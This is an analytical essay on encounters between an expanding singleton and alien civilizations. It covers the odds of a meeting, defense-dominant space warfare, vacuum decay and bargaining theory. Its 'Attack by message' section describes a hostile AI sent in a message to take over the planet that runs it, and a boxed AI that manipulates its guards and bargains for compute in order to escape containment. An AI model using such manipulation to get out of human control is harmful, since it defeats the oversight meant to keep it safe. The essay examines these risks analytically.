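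Barta is right that the argument depends on the reference class, and I know of no principle that settles the choice. In practice, though, the choice makes little difference. In Cook's table, switching to a version of SSA that counts the aliens raises the chance that we are alone only from 85% to 89%. The objection does not affect SIA, because the number of aliens elsewhere cancels out and only the number of observers in our position matters.

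### Which date is right?

Several dates for a first encounter are in circulation, and some of them refer to different events.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million to 2 billion years from now | Our descendants meet an expanding civilization | Hanson and colleagues |
| Probably not for hundreds of millions of years | An expanding civilization from Earth sees another | Center on Long-Term Risk |
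| About 1.5 billion years (median) | One becomes visible from Earth, in the universe that fits best | Center on Long-Term Risk |
| About 20 billion years (median) | One becomes visible from Earth, in the universe that matters most to a total utilitarian | Center on Long-Term Risk |

Most of these figures are compatible. Ignoring the expansion of space, a civilization that started today 1.5 billion light years away would become visible from Earth in 1.5 billion years. But if a singleton also left Earth today, and both spread at 80% of light speed, they would meet after about 940 million years. That is close to the middle of Hanson's range and to the "billion years" that Kipping and Hanson use as a round number. However, in Overcoming Bias, Hanson rejects another figure that Kipping attributed to the model, a one in 10,000 chance that humanity will expand. The paper tries many values for this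 chance and does not endorse any.

Cook's "hundreds of millions of years" is a cautious minimum, not a forecast. People who cite Cook for "billions of years" can point to the medians of 1.5 and 20 billion years, but the longer one comes from a universe that Cook selected for how much is at stake in it, so it is not an estimate of when anything will happen. All of these dates assume that we are not alone, although SSA can give a large share of the probability to our being alone.

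In a newer estimate, Manuel Scherf and Helmut Lammer calculate that our closest technological neighbors in the galaxy may be about 33,000 light years away, according to *Alien civilizations may be far rarer than hoped study suggests* (Schreiber, 2025). For one to exist at the same time as us, it would have to last at least 280,000 years. Such a civilization must have stayed near home, because spreading at even a fifth of light speed for that long would have taken it 56,000 light years, far enough to reach us.

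The choice between SSA and SIA matters much more for a longer-lasting singleton. If the singleton lasted ten million years, a meeting would be very unlikely under either rule. If it lasted trillions of years and expanded, a meeting would be almost certain under SIA but would have at most a 15% chance under Cook's middle version of SSA. Someone who found the two rules equally plausible would put the chance in the second case a little below 60%. A modest change in how plausible they found each rule would change that estimate a lot, and astronomical observations can't directly show which rule is right.

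## Could one such power destroy, conquer or subvert another?

An alien power could end a singleton by destroying it, taking its territory or corrupting the machines that run it. Finnveden and colleagues suggested that nobody might be able to dislodge a civilization that already holds its territory, but they did not work through a war. Beren Millidge does so in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), arguing that war in space seems mostly defense-dominant, meaning that holding territory requires far fewer resources than capturing or destroying it. Millidge, who is not a physicist, applies known physics to machines that nobody has built, and warns that specific points could easily be wrong. Some of the numbers are wrong, but correcting them does not change the main conclusion.

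Millidge imagines two civilizations, one in the Milky Way and one in Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. Each can use the energy of its whole galaxy and has developed all useful technology, and their resources differ by at most a factor of about ten. Nothing travels faster than light. The distance is short by intergalactic standards, which helps the attacker.

### Lasers

The attacker's fastest weapon is light. Collectors around billions of stars could each turn part of their star's output into a laser beam, with the beams timed to arrive together. Millidge puts their combined power at 10³⁵ watts. Pulling the Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 10³² joules, so the beams could do it in a thousandth of a second. (Millidge says ten microseconds because of a division error.) The defenders would get no warning, because no signal travels faster than light.

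However, a beam of light spreads as it travels. If it has wavelength λ and leaves a mirror of diameter D, then after a distance L it covers a spot with a radius of about

r = 1.22 × λ × L / D

At a wavelength of 1 micrometer, a laser fired from Andromeda with a mirror 1,000 km across would make a spot in the Milky Way with a radius of about 30 million km. Millidge thinks that mirrors thousands of kilometers across could concentrate the beam on a spot a few hundred kilometers wide, but shrinking the radius to 300 km would take a mirror about 96 million km across, or 0.6 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Telescopes obey the same formula, and Millidge applies it correctly elsewhere in the essay, finding that a telescope able to make out a single kilometer in Andromeda would have to be about 100 times as wide as the Earth-Sun distance.

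This makes the weapon harder to build but does not rule it out. A swarm of collectors around a star can easily be wider than the Earth-Sun distance, so an array of the right size would fit. Its parts would have to stay in phase to within a fraction of a micrometer. They would also have to sit close together, because an array that fills only 1% of its area puts only about 1% of its light into the spot. Rob Wiblin, who retells Millidge's analysis for 80,000 Hours, considers a planet-sized target, which would take a mirror only about 4.5 million km across.

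Even the small mirrors would endanger planets. If all 10³⁵ watts came from mirrors 1,000 km across, the Earth would catch only about one part in 20 million of that power, but that would still pull it apart within hours.

Delay is the defender's main protection. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker can predict a star's position over those five million years well enough to hit it, but not the position of a habitat that occasionally changes course. Suppose a target changes its speed by 1 km per second just after emitting the last light the attacker sees before firing. The table shows how far the target will be from its expected position when the beam arrives.

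| Distance between attacker and target | Delay | Error in aim |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km, in Earth orbit | 0.007 seconds | 7 meters |
| 20 light minutes, from Earth to Mars | 40 minutes | 2,400 km |
| 4.2 light years, to the nearest star | 8.4 years | 270 million km |
| 100,000 light years, across the Milky Way | 200,000 years | 0.7 light years |
| 2.5 million light years, from Andromeda | 5 million years | 17 light years |

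Anders Sandberg, who designed the intergalactic probes with Armstrong, has made the same point about weapons in general. Objects in Earth orbit are close together and move fast, so lasers, missiles and debris are very dangerous there. Someone on Mars is much harder to hit, because a missile takes months to arrive and the target can move. Sandberg concludes that war looks unlikely at some scales and not at others. Better engines might make even neighboring stars easy to attack, but on the largest scales the expansion of space moves everyone farther apart.

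To destroy billions of moving habitats, the attacker would have to sweep the whole galaxy. A power of 10³⁵ watts spread over the face of the Milky Way would be roughly ten thousand times fainter than moonlight. If the attacker concentrated it on one patch after another, it would need about 220 million years to put a billion joules on every square meter, enough to boil off less than two centimeters of steel. An attacker that used all its galaxy's starlight might need only a few million years, but a few meters of rock would still protect a habitat.

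### Projectiles

To hit a moving target, an attacker needs a weapon that can steer. Millidge proposes the relativistic kill vehicle, a projectile that flies at close to the speed of light and needs no explosives. *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) cites a calculation that one ton at 99% of light speed would strike with the energy of 130 billion tons of TNT, about 20 times the world's nuclear arsenal. Such a projectile could survey the target galaxy during the last tens of thousands of years of its flight, choose a habitat and correct its course until it hit.

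The attacker could easily hide a single launch. A one-ton projectile at 90% of light speed carries about 1.2 × 10²⁰ joules, which the Sun gives off in a third of a microsecond. But a projectile is slower than the light from its own launch. If it covers D light years at a fraction β of the speed of light, that light arrives ahead of it by

D × (1/β − 1) years

An attack from Andromeda would give about 280,000 years of warning at 90% of light speed, 25,000 years at 99% and 2,500 years at 99.9%. Going from 90% to 99% takes less than five times as much energy but cuts the warning by a factor of eleven, so an attacker would want to travel as fast as it could.

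If nobody notices the launch, the same formula gives the warning time from an outpost that detects the projectile as it passes. An outpost one light year from the target would give 41 days' warning of a projectile travelling at 90% of light speed, less than four days at 99% and less than nine hours at 99.9%.

The defenders can make the projectile miss without destroying it, by blinding its sensors, wrecking its thrusters and pushing it slightly sideways. It will then almost certainly fly on through the galaxy without hitting anything. With light pressure alone, they would need about 7 × 10¹² joules to push a one-ton projectile sideways at 10 meters per second, which would put it more than 800 km off course within a day. The attacker used 17 million times as much energy to launch it, so the defenders would use less energy even if nearly all their light missed. The spreading of light hardly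 affects them, because they fire over much shorter distances. At one light hour, a 1,000 km mirror can focus its beam to a spot less than three meters wide.

An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, objects that deflecting a million-ton projectile would take about 10²⁰ joules. Even if that is right, launching it would take 10²⁶ joules, a million times as much.

The defenders also have to stop the projectiles quickly enough. Millidge considers attacks with up to a quintillion (10¹⁸) projectiles. If each weighed one ton, accelerating them all to 90% of light speed would take the attacker only about 20 minutes at its 10³⁵ watts of power. If the defenders lived in ten billion habitats, each habitat would face 100 million projectiles. Millidge guesses that the lasers around one star could deal with hundreds or thousands per second. At a thousand per second, 100 million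 would take 28 hours. Outposts one light year away would give enough warning of projectiles moving at 99% of light speed, but at 99.9% the outposts would have to be at least three light years away.

Defenders would also have to stop practically every projectile, since one hit destroys a habitat. Defending takes far less energy than attacking, but the weakest step in the case for defense is the assumption that anyone could track and aim that reliably.

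Dust would help the defenders. A one-milligram grain that hits a projectile moving at 90% of light speed releases as much energy as 28 tons of TNT. Millidge suggests spreading thin clouds of dust along the projectiles' likely paths, which would damage them and make them easier to see.

### Invasion

Lasers and projectiles can only destroy, so an attacker that wants territory eventually has to send ships that stop. Braking takes a lot of fuel. In Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion design, a 15-ton probe delivers a 30-gram replicator, and an invader would need to land much more than that.

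Braking also reveals the fleet, because the exhaust has to point toward the target, and Millidge expects the burn to last thousands of years. A magnetic sail, which slows down by dragging against interstellar gas, would save fuel, but the drag would make it glow too. The invaders would then arrive with no industry and with supply lines millions of years long, against defenders who already had factories there.

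For these reasons Millidge expects an invasion to come last. The attacker would spend millions of years mapping the other galaxy. It would launch its projectiles first and fire its lasers 280,000 years later, so that both arrived together. It would then keep bombarding blindly, because more than five million years would pass between the first launch and the first sight of the damage. It would send small self-copying probes to settle among the wreckage only once the defenses were badly damaged. If the probes survived, they could build lasers inside the galaxy, where the delay in aiming is at most 200,000 years instead of five million.

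### A galaxy built to survive

A civilization's best defense is to have no targets worth attacking. Attacking the one Millidge describes would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". Its defenders extract the hydrogen from their stars and divide it among billions of habitats, each with enough fuel for billions of years. The habitats change orbit at random every few thousand years. The defenders treat anything that has to stay in one place, such as a power station around the black hole at the center of the galaxy, as expendable. They keep spare factories cold and dark on obscure orbits, and store copies of every mind elsewhere.

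The defenders would add a network of telescopes and outposts reaching far outside the galaxy, lasers with overlapping fields of fire, and a force to hunt down any probe that gets through. They would also keep weapons for a counterattack, which would not stop the first strike but would increase the attacker's losses.

The defenders must have all of this in place before any sign of war. They cannot wait to scatter until they see an attack, because they would see the lasers only as they hit. They also cannot judge a neighbor's intentions by what it builds, since an array that sends power between stars in peacetime can also serve as a weapon.

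One defense Millidge proposes, sheltering vital equipment in the "shadow" of a black hole, fails. As the anonymous critique points out, a black hole bends passing light toward the line behind it, so an attacker could aim slightly to one side and gravity would direct the beam onto the target. The critique's other main objections are weaker. It argues that lasers all over a galaxy could not coordinate in time, but their operators could agree on a target and a date long in advance. It also argues that scattered habitats give off as much waste heat as crowded ones. This is true, but the defenders only need to spread the heat so evenly that no spot is worth firing at, and don't need to hide it.

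Millidge concludes that if two civilizations are equally advanced and well prepared, an attacker would use far more resources than it could hope to gain. The war could last millions or even billions of years and would leave both sides with fewer resources. The attacker's odds get worse at distances beyond Andromeda. The likely result is a universe divided into stable territories, where whoever settles a galaxy first keeps it.

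This supports the view that a singleton could hold its territory for as long as it kept its goals. But this defense has a drawback that matters more to a singleton than to other civilizations. Minds think fastest when their parts are close together, and a government can most easily watch subjects who stay in one place. A regime scattered among billions of wandering habitats, with reserves on secret orbits, would be very hard for outsiders to destroy, but its own center would also find it much harder to police. The regime would depend on each habitat staying loyal on its own.

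### When the attacker can win

In Millidge's analysis, defense wins only if the defender has prepared. An unprepared galaxy-scale civilization would live mainly in swarms around its stars, because that uses starlight most efficiently, and a single surprise laser attack could cripple it.

A young civilization is even easier to destroy. Everyone alive today lives on one planet, whose orbit an astronomer could predict millions of years ahead. A new singleton would have its data centers there too. If it banned colonies out of the fear Hanson describes, it would remain on one planet and never gain the defensive advantages of a settled galaxy. Newly settled galaxies at the edge of an expanding singleton would also be vulnerable until they built up their defenses.

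A young civilization is unlikely to be attacked in time, though. Turchin and Denkenberger suppose that the typical distance between civilizations is a billion light years, that they expand at half the speed of light, and that humanity needs another 1,000 years to use the whole power of the Sun. The expanding wave would take two billion years to arrive, so the chance that it does so within those 1,000 years is about one in two million. (Their own figure is four times higher, because they multiplied by the speed where they should have divided.)

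Millidge and Wiblin add that powerful neighbors could have seen life on Earth for hundreds of millions of years, and that nobody has destroyed it. This is some evidence that no hostile galaxy-scale civilization is nearby, but it is weaker than it looks, because if one had sterilized a planet, nobody there would be left to notice.

An attacker might also be willing to fight no matter how many resources it used. Millidge gives the example of a civilization that hates another for ideological reasons and is willing to bombard it forever. Sandberg imagines one that cares only about reducing suffering and believes its neighbor's use of resources causes suffering. Such a siege would be visible across the universe and might bring in third parties, but they would take millions of years to arrive. Even powers that do weigh the resources they would lose might sometimes fight because of problems in bargaining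 rather than because of the weapons they have.

Shorter distances help the attacker. When neighboring solar systems fight, or two factions share a galaxy, a laser's aim is only years or centuries out of date and projectiles give less warning. Millidge thinks the defender still has a small advantage. Because that advantage is small, the early settlement of a galaxy is the most dangerous period, especially if colonists from two civilizations arrive at about the same time.

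Two civilizations that meet may also differ greatly in size. In Hanson and colleagues' model, one could hold 300 times as many galaxies as the other. That would not be enough to defeat the smaller one if attacking takes millions of times the resources of defending, as the energy figures for a single projectile suggest. If decoys, misses and the inefficiency of living in scattered habitats reduced the ratio to ten, the larger power would have more than enough, provided it could use its distant resources. Nobody has calculated the ratio for a whole war.

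The only numerical estimate of whether space is defense-dominant is a commenter's guess. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worried about competition with "locusts", beings that might spread at the expense of everything else. A commenter replied that defense dominance was perhaps 80% likely, so locusts would reduce the future's value by only about 20%. The argument, which resembles Millidge's, is that whoever reaches resources first can defend them with a small fraction of what an attacker would need. The commenter's main reason for doubt was that the most efficient structures may be too slow to dodge attacks, in which case their owners would have to choose between wealth and safety.

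### Weapons that only destroy

In that exchange, "defense-dominant" means that others cannot easily take your resources, though they may still be able to destroy them. Vacuum decay is the clearest example of a weapon that destroys without conquering.

Physicists do not know whether empty space is in its lowest-energy state. If it is not, enough energy in a small enough volume might tip a patch of space into a lower one. The patch would then grow at nearly the speed of light and tear apart all matter it reached. This is extremely unlikely to happen by itself, even over cosmic timescales, but the same commenter put the chance that somebody in this universe could cause it deliberately at around 40%, based on what well-informed people had said.

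None of Millidge's defenses would work against a vacuum decay bubble. Moving habitats could not dodge it because it would fill all the space around them, and nobody would see it coming. Only distance would protect a civilization, since a bubble that started today outside the affectable universe would never reach Earth.

Tristan Cook examined vacuum decay in an appendix to the Center on Long-Term Risk model. Under one set of assumptions about how often civilizations arise, if one in a thousand triggered the decay soon after reaching our stage, about half of space would end up inside bubbles of decayed vacuum. The danger would end only with the era of isolation, which Cook puts at about 200 billion years. He also notes that civilizations might trigger the decay when they meet, as a scorched-earth policy.

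Such bubbles would also limit how late new civilizations could appear, as expanding civilizations do in Hanson and colleagues' model, so humanity's early appearance doesn't favor either explanation.

Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) lists other dangers that could end a galaxy-spanning civilization. For each, Stone guesses the chance that the danger is possible at all and the chance that it would end such a civilization once it began.

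| Danger | Possible? | Fatal to a galactic civilization? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-copying machines that hunt down civilizations | 100% | 75% |
| Hostile superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter, which might convert ordinary matter on contact | 20% | 80% |
| Deliberate changes to the constants of physics | 10% | 100% |

Stone expects that the list covers less than half of the real dangers, and argues that one of them will almost certainly happen eventually. Suppose a galaxy contains a billion settled star systems, and each has a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of setting off a galaxy-wide disaster. The risk for the whole galaxy is then one in a thousand per century. That risk reaches about 63% over 100,000 years, and the disaster is practically certain within a million years.

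This argument depends on many independent actors. If all of a singleton's branches followed the same rules, they would not be a billion actors taking separate risks. Stone suggests that an aligned superintelligence able to watch a whole galaxy might prevent such disasters. But it could do this only inside its own territory. Stone thinks aliens may be more dangerous than superintelligence, because they could build a superintelligence themselves and nobody here would have any say in what they did.

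Some readers think Stone is too gloomy. One argues in a reply to Stone's post that most of the listed dangers either have a defense or rest on shaky physics. Another points out that probes fleeing in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light could put some of civilization out of reach. This escape works only for probes that get far enough away that the expansion of space keeps a bubble moving at light speed from reaching them. Without that expansion, the bubble would eventually catch them all.

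If vacuum decay is possible, a singleton cannot count on being safe from it. Using it as a weapon would kill the regime and its subjects together, so it would liberate no one, and the attacker would gain no territory. The threat of such an attack might still be very useful.

### Probes that arrive early

Self-copying probes are dangerous mainly if they start copying themselves before anyone is watching. A 30-gram replicator needs 83 doublings to turn a planet the size of Mercury into copies of itself. At one doubling a year, that would take 83 years, too little time for help to arrive from the other side of the galaxy. Each star system would therefore have to deal with its own intruders and notice them in the first few decades.

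Millidge thinks a mature civilization could watch every star system closely enough to guard it against incoming probes. But probes that arrived before the civilization existed would not have to get past these defenses. Turchin and Denkenberger consider the possibility that small alien machines already lie dormant in the solar system and would become active if humanity crossed some threshold. Ivliev describes quiet probes that would be just as hard to find, but doubts that any came this way. Searching the local asteroids would be a sensible early task for a singleton, and it would need to repeat the search in every system it settled.

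A power that has filled its territory leaves less for an intruder to use. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that a wave of AI sent out by humanity would use up the raw materials an alien wave would need to copy itself. But a more advanced power might still seize what was left, such as the energy of the stars.

Unknown physics could change any of this. Millidge assumes that faster-than-light travel and wormholes are impossible, and says that the conclusions can't be relied on if they exist. If an attacker could carry one end of a wormhole inside a probe and send its forces through the other, its supplies would no longer take millions of years to arrive. The defenders could also use wormholes to send reinforcements, so it is not obvious who would gain more. Arguments from known physics can show at most that a galaxy is defensible against the weapons people have thought of.

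### Attack by message

In a footnote, Millidge sets aside attacks on software and beliefs, assuming that cryptography favors the defender and that a unified civilization would constantly correct its own errors. A recipient can use cryptography to verify who sent a message, but not whether the argument in it is sound or whether a program does what its sender promises.

A message takes fewer resources to send than any other weapon, and only a laser travels as fast, so an expanding civilization's signals could arrive long before its ships. According to Turchin and Denkenberger, a hostile message would need a beacon to attract attention, simple pictures to teach a language, bait such as advanced technology, plans for a simple computer, and a program to run on it. The program would be an AI that learned quickly and kept its makers' goals. Once people ran it, the AI could take over the planet and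 use it to send out the same message again. Unlike honest messages, these would multiply, so they might make up most of the messages anyone receives.

They call this the most immediate danger from aliens because it threatens only civilizations that have computers but no advanced AI of their own. Humanity is in that position now, but a singleton might not be.

*Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (Hippke and Learned, 2018) explains why nobody could be sure that a message from an alien civilization was safe. People could print a simple picture and study it on paper, where only its meaning could do harm. Longer messages would need a computer. Even TeX, the typesetting language mathematicians use, is a full programming language, so a page of equations could hide a virus. A sender might also compress the message, and unpacking it would mean running the sender's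 instructions billions of times.

Hippke and Learned then imagine the most careful test they can. The message contains an AI that claims to hold a galactic library, and a government runs it on an isolated computer on the Moon, with fusion bombs ready to destroy it. The AI offers a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing power. At night it talks to a guard whose daughter is dying. The public learns about the AI, and some people demand its release. Hippke and Learned argue that if the AI has some chance of escaping in each period, it will eventually escape.

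That last step holds only if the experiment never ends. With a 1% chance of escape each year, the AI has a 63% chance of escaping within a century, but only a 1% chance if its keepers destroy it after one year. The outcome is therefore not certain, though the message is still not safe, since one year may be enough. Hippke and Learned themselves think the danger is very small and the possible benefit very large, and they strongly encourage people to read any message that arrives.

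A singleton would be a harder target in some ways, because it would not rely on a few tired guards and could analyze the message with AIs as clever as the sender's. But a hostile sender could deliberately exploit any flaw that all the singleton's AIs shared, a weakness that a planet of quarreling nations would not have.

An AI might keep its goals separate from everything else it knows, in which case no new fact could change them. But people's values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if an AI's were too, some new experience might shift them. Finnveden and colleagues accept that some AIs might remain stable only if someone shielded them from certain information. A regime can control what its own subjects tell its AIs, but not what an alien superintelligence, perhaps with a billion years' head start in studying minds, decides to broadcast.

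Ignoring radio signals might not be enough to protect an AI. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* warns that an AI could be subverted without receiving any signal. If it modeled a distant hostile superintelligence's thinking in detail, it might in effect be running that mind inside itself, and the simulated mind might take over. Arbital therefore advises against letting an AI model distant civilizations unless its makers are extremely confident in its values.

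A singleton defending itself against projectiles has to watch the sky in every direction and think hard about what its neighbors might do, but to avoid being subverted by their messages, it should give them as little attention as possible. It could reduce this conflict by leaving the watching to simple machines that record and pass on only the position, speed and heat of objects. Judging an alien power's intentions would still require a more intelligent system, which would be exposed to that power's messages.

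An attacker could also get in through the regime's own colonies. Its branches would have good reason to trust messages from each other, including corrections to their goals, and a captured branch could exploit that trust. *Space settlement and the time of perils* considers a hostile superintelligence that tries to trick other settled planets into listening. It notes that even the dictatorships of the twentieth century could not keep everyone from hearing foreign radio, but suggests that planets that managed to cut themselves off might survive indefinitely. Humanity as a whole might survive if only a minority succeeded. A singleton whose branches stopped listening to each other would keep its territory out of the enemy's hands, but could no longer correct its branches.

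## Would they fight or strike a bargain?

A war between two well-defended powers would probably leave both with less than they started with, so each has a reason to look for a deal. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational human leaders ever fight, since war destroys part of what they are fighting over.

### Why some deal beats fighting

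Suppose two powers dispute a prize worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 in the fighting, win or lose. Each can then expect 50 − 10 = 40 from war. Any split between 40–60 and 60–40 gives both of them more than that, so both would do better to settle.

The same holds when one side is stronger. If a power would win with probability p, and war would cost it c₁ and its rival c₂ as shares of the prize, the power prefers any deal that gives it more than p − c₁ to war. Its rival prefers conceding any share smaller than p + c₂. The range of deals both prefer to war is c₁ + c₂ wide, or 20 points in the example.

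If Millidge is right that attack in space takes far more resources than defense, the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war is much wider. Suppose a power has a 10% chance of taking a neighbor's galaxy and would spend 30% of the galaxy's value trying. Attacking would lose it 20% of the galaxy's value on average, so both sides would rather keep the existing border than fight.

This assumes that neither side values fighting for its own sake and that neither would rather gamble on getting everything than accept a guaranteed share. Fearon then considers why rational powers might still fail to reach or keep a deal. They may have private information, they may be unable to commit to keeping a deal, or the stakes may be impossible to divide.

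### Hidden strength

Suppose one of the two powers has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning from 50% to 80%. It expects 80 − 10 = 70 from war and will accept nothing less. Its rival still thinks the odds are even and will concede at most 60, so no deal satisfies both. The stronger power could announce its weapon, but a weak power would make the same claim to get better terms, so the rival has no reason to believe it. Demonstrating the weapon might help the rival defend against it.

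Distance makes this worse, because information from another galaxy arrives millions of years late. Two expanding civilizations that share a frontier get more recent information about each other there, but what each knows about the other's interior is still old.

Technological maturity should make a bargain easier, because the laws of physics are the same for everyone. Two powers that had invented everything useful would know roughly what each other's weapons could do, and could estimate how much territory the other held. They would know much less about each other's goals.

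Advanced AIs might also be able to verify each other's decision procedures, for example by reading source code, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out. This would let a peaceful power prove it is peaceful, but it would also make an aggressive power's threats more believable and therefore more tempting to make. However, a power that receives a copy of its neighbor's code has no easy way to check that the neighbor is using the same code across a million galaxies.

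### Promises without an enforcer

A commitment problem arises when both sides prefer a deal to war but one of them can't be trusted to keep it. The classic case is a rising power. Suppose an old power and a younger one are evenly matched today, but the younger one will soon have an 80% chance of winning a war. The old power can expect 40 of the 100 at stake if it fights now. After the shift, the younger power will expect 70 from war, so it will leave the old power no more than 30. The younger power can promise to be generous later, but nothing will make it keep the promise once it is stronger.

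The political scientist Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that a declining state fights when the shift in power is larger than the surplus that peace would save. Here the shift is 30 points and the surplus is 20. The younger power could try to transfer resources in advance, but almost any transfer today would be small compared with the share that a ruler expecting to last a trillion years would lose later.

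Great patience therefore makes rising powers more dangerous, although it discourages ordinary cheating. A power that breaks a treaty gains once and loses all future cooperation, which is a worse trade the more it cares about the distant future.

On Earth, courts and police can enforce a deal. Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), a philosophy blog, discusses Émile Torres's argument that nobody could create such an authority between the stars, so a colonized universe would fall into Thomas Hobbes's war of all against all. Within its own territory, a singleton has the authority that Torres thinks impossible, but it has none over aliens.

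Two AI powers might be able to enforce a treaty by designing a joint AI, each checking every step of its construction, and giving it enough weapons to punish whichever side broke the treaty. A power could also send a copy of itself to live among its neighbors as an inspector, which would not have to wait millions of years for instructions. Both plans require physical contact and expose each side to the kind of subversion that a hostile message could bring.

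Sudden shifts in power should also become rarer once there is nothing useful left to invent and no empty space left to claim. The worst time to meet is before then, when one side is much younger or still has empty galaxies to fill.

### Indivisible stakes and expensive peace

Galaxies, stars and energy are easy to divide, unlike a throne. Even an indivisible prize shouldn't cause a war by itself, because two evenly matched powers could toss a coin for it. Each would have the same 50% chance as in a war, without the losses from fighting. But the loser of the toss might refuse to hand over the prize, which is why Powell argues that indivisible stakes are really commitment problems.

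The political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2005), in *Causes of War*, adds that keeping the peace also uses up resources. If the defenses Millidge describes took 15 of each side's 50 points forever, each would keep only 35, less than the 40 it could expect from a war that permanently ended the rivalry. But this argument holds only if the war would eliminate the rival, and strong defenses make that unlikely.

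### The dark forest

According to a more pessimistic argument, named after Cixin Liu's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), civilizations would never get as far as negotiating. The argument has four premises.

1. Every civilization puts its own survival first, and all of them need matter and energy, which are finite.
2. No civilization can be sure that another is peaceful, or that the other believes it to be peaceful. Messages don't help, because a hostile civilization would send the same friendly ones.
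3. Technology can advance so suddenly that a civilization that looks primitive may be the stronger one by the time anybody reaches it.
4. A strike can destroy a civilization before it responds, at little risk to the striker.

If all four are true, the safest policy is to hide and to destroy anyone you find. This would also explain why we have detected no signals from alien civilizations.

Mutual fear can cause a war even when both sides would prefer peace. Suppose peace is worth 100 to each of two civilizations, while striking a neighbor that holds back is worth 90. If both strike, each gets 20, and a civilization that holds back and is struck gets nothing. A civilization then does better by holding back only if it is more than two-thirds sure its neighbor will hold back too. If each thinks the odds are even, both should strike. In *A Game of Stars*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) argue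 that first contact could create this kind of situation, because the two sides might never learn to understand each other's messages.

In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economist Wim Naudé applies the argument to AI. He expects AI on Earth to improve itself until it becomes superintelligent, then becomes a singleton, and eventually colonizes the galaxy. If Earth is not special, the same should have happened elsewhere, perhaps hundreds of millions of years ago, so any advanced aliens we meet will probably be AIs. We will have no way to align those AIs with human values, even if we learn to align our own.

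The claim that advanced aliens would be AIs seems plausible, since machines travel better and last longer than living bodies. Naudé's belief that such aliens almost certainly exist is less well supported. Naudé multiplies the number of planets by a guess that 1% of them produce intelligent life, and Sandberg and colleagues showed that this kind of best guess is misleading.

Naudé then sets out a simple game. Earth can broadcast a signal or stay silent, and an alien civilization that hears the signal can reply, stay silent or strike. A strike is worth −1 to Earth. It is worth some positive amount to the aliens because it removes a possible threat. Every other outcome is worth zero to both. The aliens should therefore strike, and Earth should stay silent.

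The payoffs in Naudé's game guarantee this result, because a strike always succeeds, nobody punishes it, and neither side gains anything from friendly contact. The argument therefore depends heavily on the fourth premise, which is the easiest to dispute.

Naudé also thinks a civilization might attack to claim resources before others can, and recommends developing AI faster as a precaution against alien AI. This is poor advice because an expanding civilization is very unlikely to come into view within the next century. Hurrying would barely reduce that danger, and it would leave less time to make our own AI safe.

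### Why a first strike is a gamble

Hiding is difficult. Signs of life on Earth have long been visible from afar, and a singleton that had filled a million galaxies could hardly hide. Dam (2026) adds in *First Attack, Final Offensive* that anything that can think or fight takes up space and is warmer than absolute zero, so others can in principle detect it, though they may not do so.

In *MAD with aliens?*, the engineer Janne Korhonen (2013) asks whether a strike would be safe for the striker. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. In 1954 a study group of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed deliberately provoking a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough hydrogen bombs to be a serious threat. The reasoning resembled the dark forest argument, but the United States never acted on the proposal, partly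 because some Soviet bombs would have got through.

Korhonen argues that an attacker between the stars would face the same problem. To escape punishment it has to identify every important target, hit them all, permanently destroy the victim's ability to strike back, and have no witnesses willing and able to act against it. The chance of punishment is

P = 1 − (P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄)

where the four factors are the chances of meeting each condition. An attacker that is 95% sure of each still has an 18.5% chance of punishment. At 90% each, the chance is 34%. Korhonen notes that strategists have considered the loss of ten cities enough to deter the United States or Russia. The ten largest American cities hold about 8% of the population.

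High confidence would also be hard to justify. Even if the Milky Way contained a million civilizations, they would be about 200 light years apart on average. An attacker would see its target as it was 200 years ago, and its weapons would take at least another 200 years to arrive. Four centuries is long enough for a civilization like ours to spread beyond its home planet. A few thousand survivors could also rebuild quickly by cosmic standards. At 1% growth a year, 5,000 people would become seven billion in about 1,400 years. (Korhonen says a little over 700, which would take 2% growth.)

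An attacker might also mistake a strong civilization for a weak one. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century raider who sees sailing boats off a modern beach and concludes that his galleon has nothing to fear. An advanced civilization might even set up a primitive-looking decoy to find out who would attack it.

These figures change when a strike is worthwhile in Naudé's game. Suppose punishment has an 18.5% chance of happening and a payoff of −1 for the aliens, the same as destruction has for Earth. A strike is then worthwhile only if removing the threat is worth more than 0.185 ÷ 0.815, or about 0.23. The aliens would need to think there was at least a 23% chance that Earth would otherwise destroy them.

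Korhonen's argument works best for civilizations that live on a few planets, where a single fast projectile could do unacceptable damage. It doesn't carry over well to a power with millions of galaxies attacking a civilization with one planet. Korhonen replies that a power with nothing to fear gains no security by destroying a harmless neighbor. That is true, but an expanding power might still want the neighbor's matter.

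*Colder Wars* argues that mutual assured destruction will fail in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed. Speed is one reason for concern. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers ships so fast that, after a year of flight, they would be only 0.15 seconds behind their own light. It concludes that a civilization moving at such speeds would have good reason to hide, or to send out probes to destroy possible enemies in advance.

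### Who else is watching

A strike might also be seen by civilizations that the attacker doesn't know about. In a 2015 analysis of the dark forest, Chao Yu concluded that the safest policy was to stay hidden and not attack, because an attack would reveal the attacker's location to others.

Jebari and Asker (2024) argue in *Saved by the Dark Forest* that if we found one civilization nearby, there would probably be many others we had not found, and something must be keeping them from attacking us. We would therefore have less reason to fear our neighbor or to strike first. Our own survival is weak evidence of restraint, because only civilizations that nobody has destroyed can make this inference. Finding that a neighbor had also survived would be better evidence.

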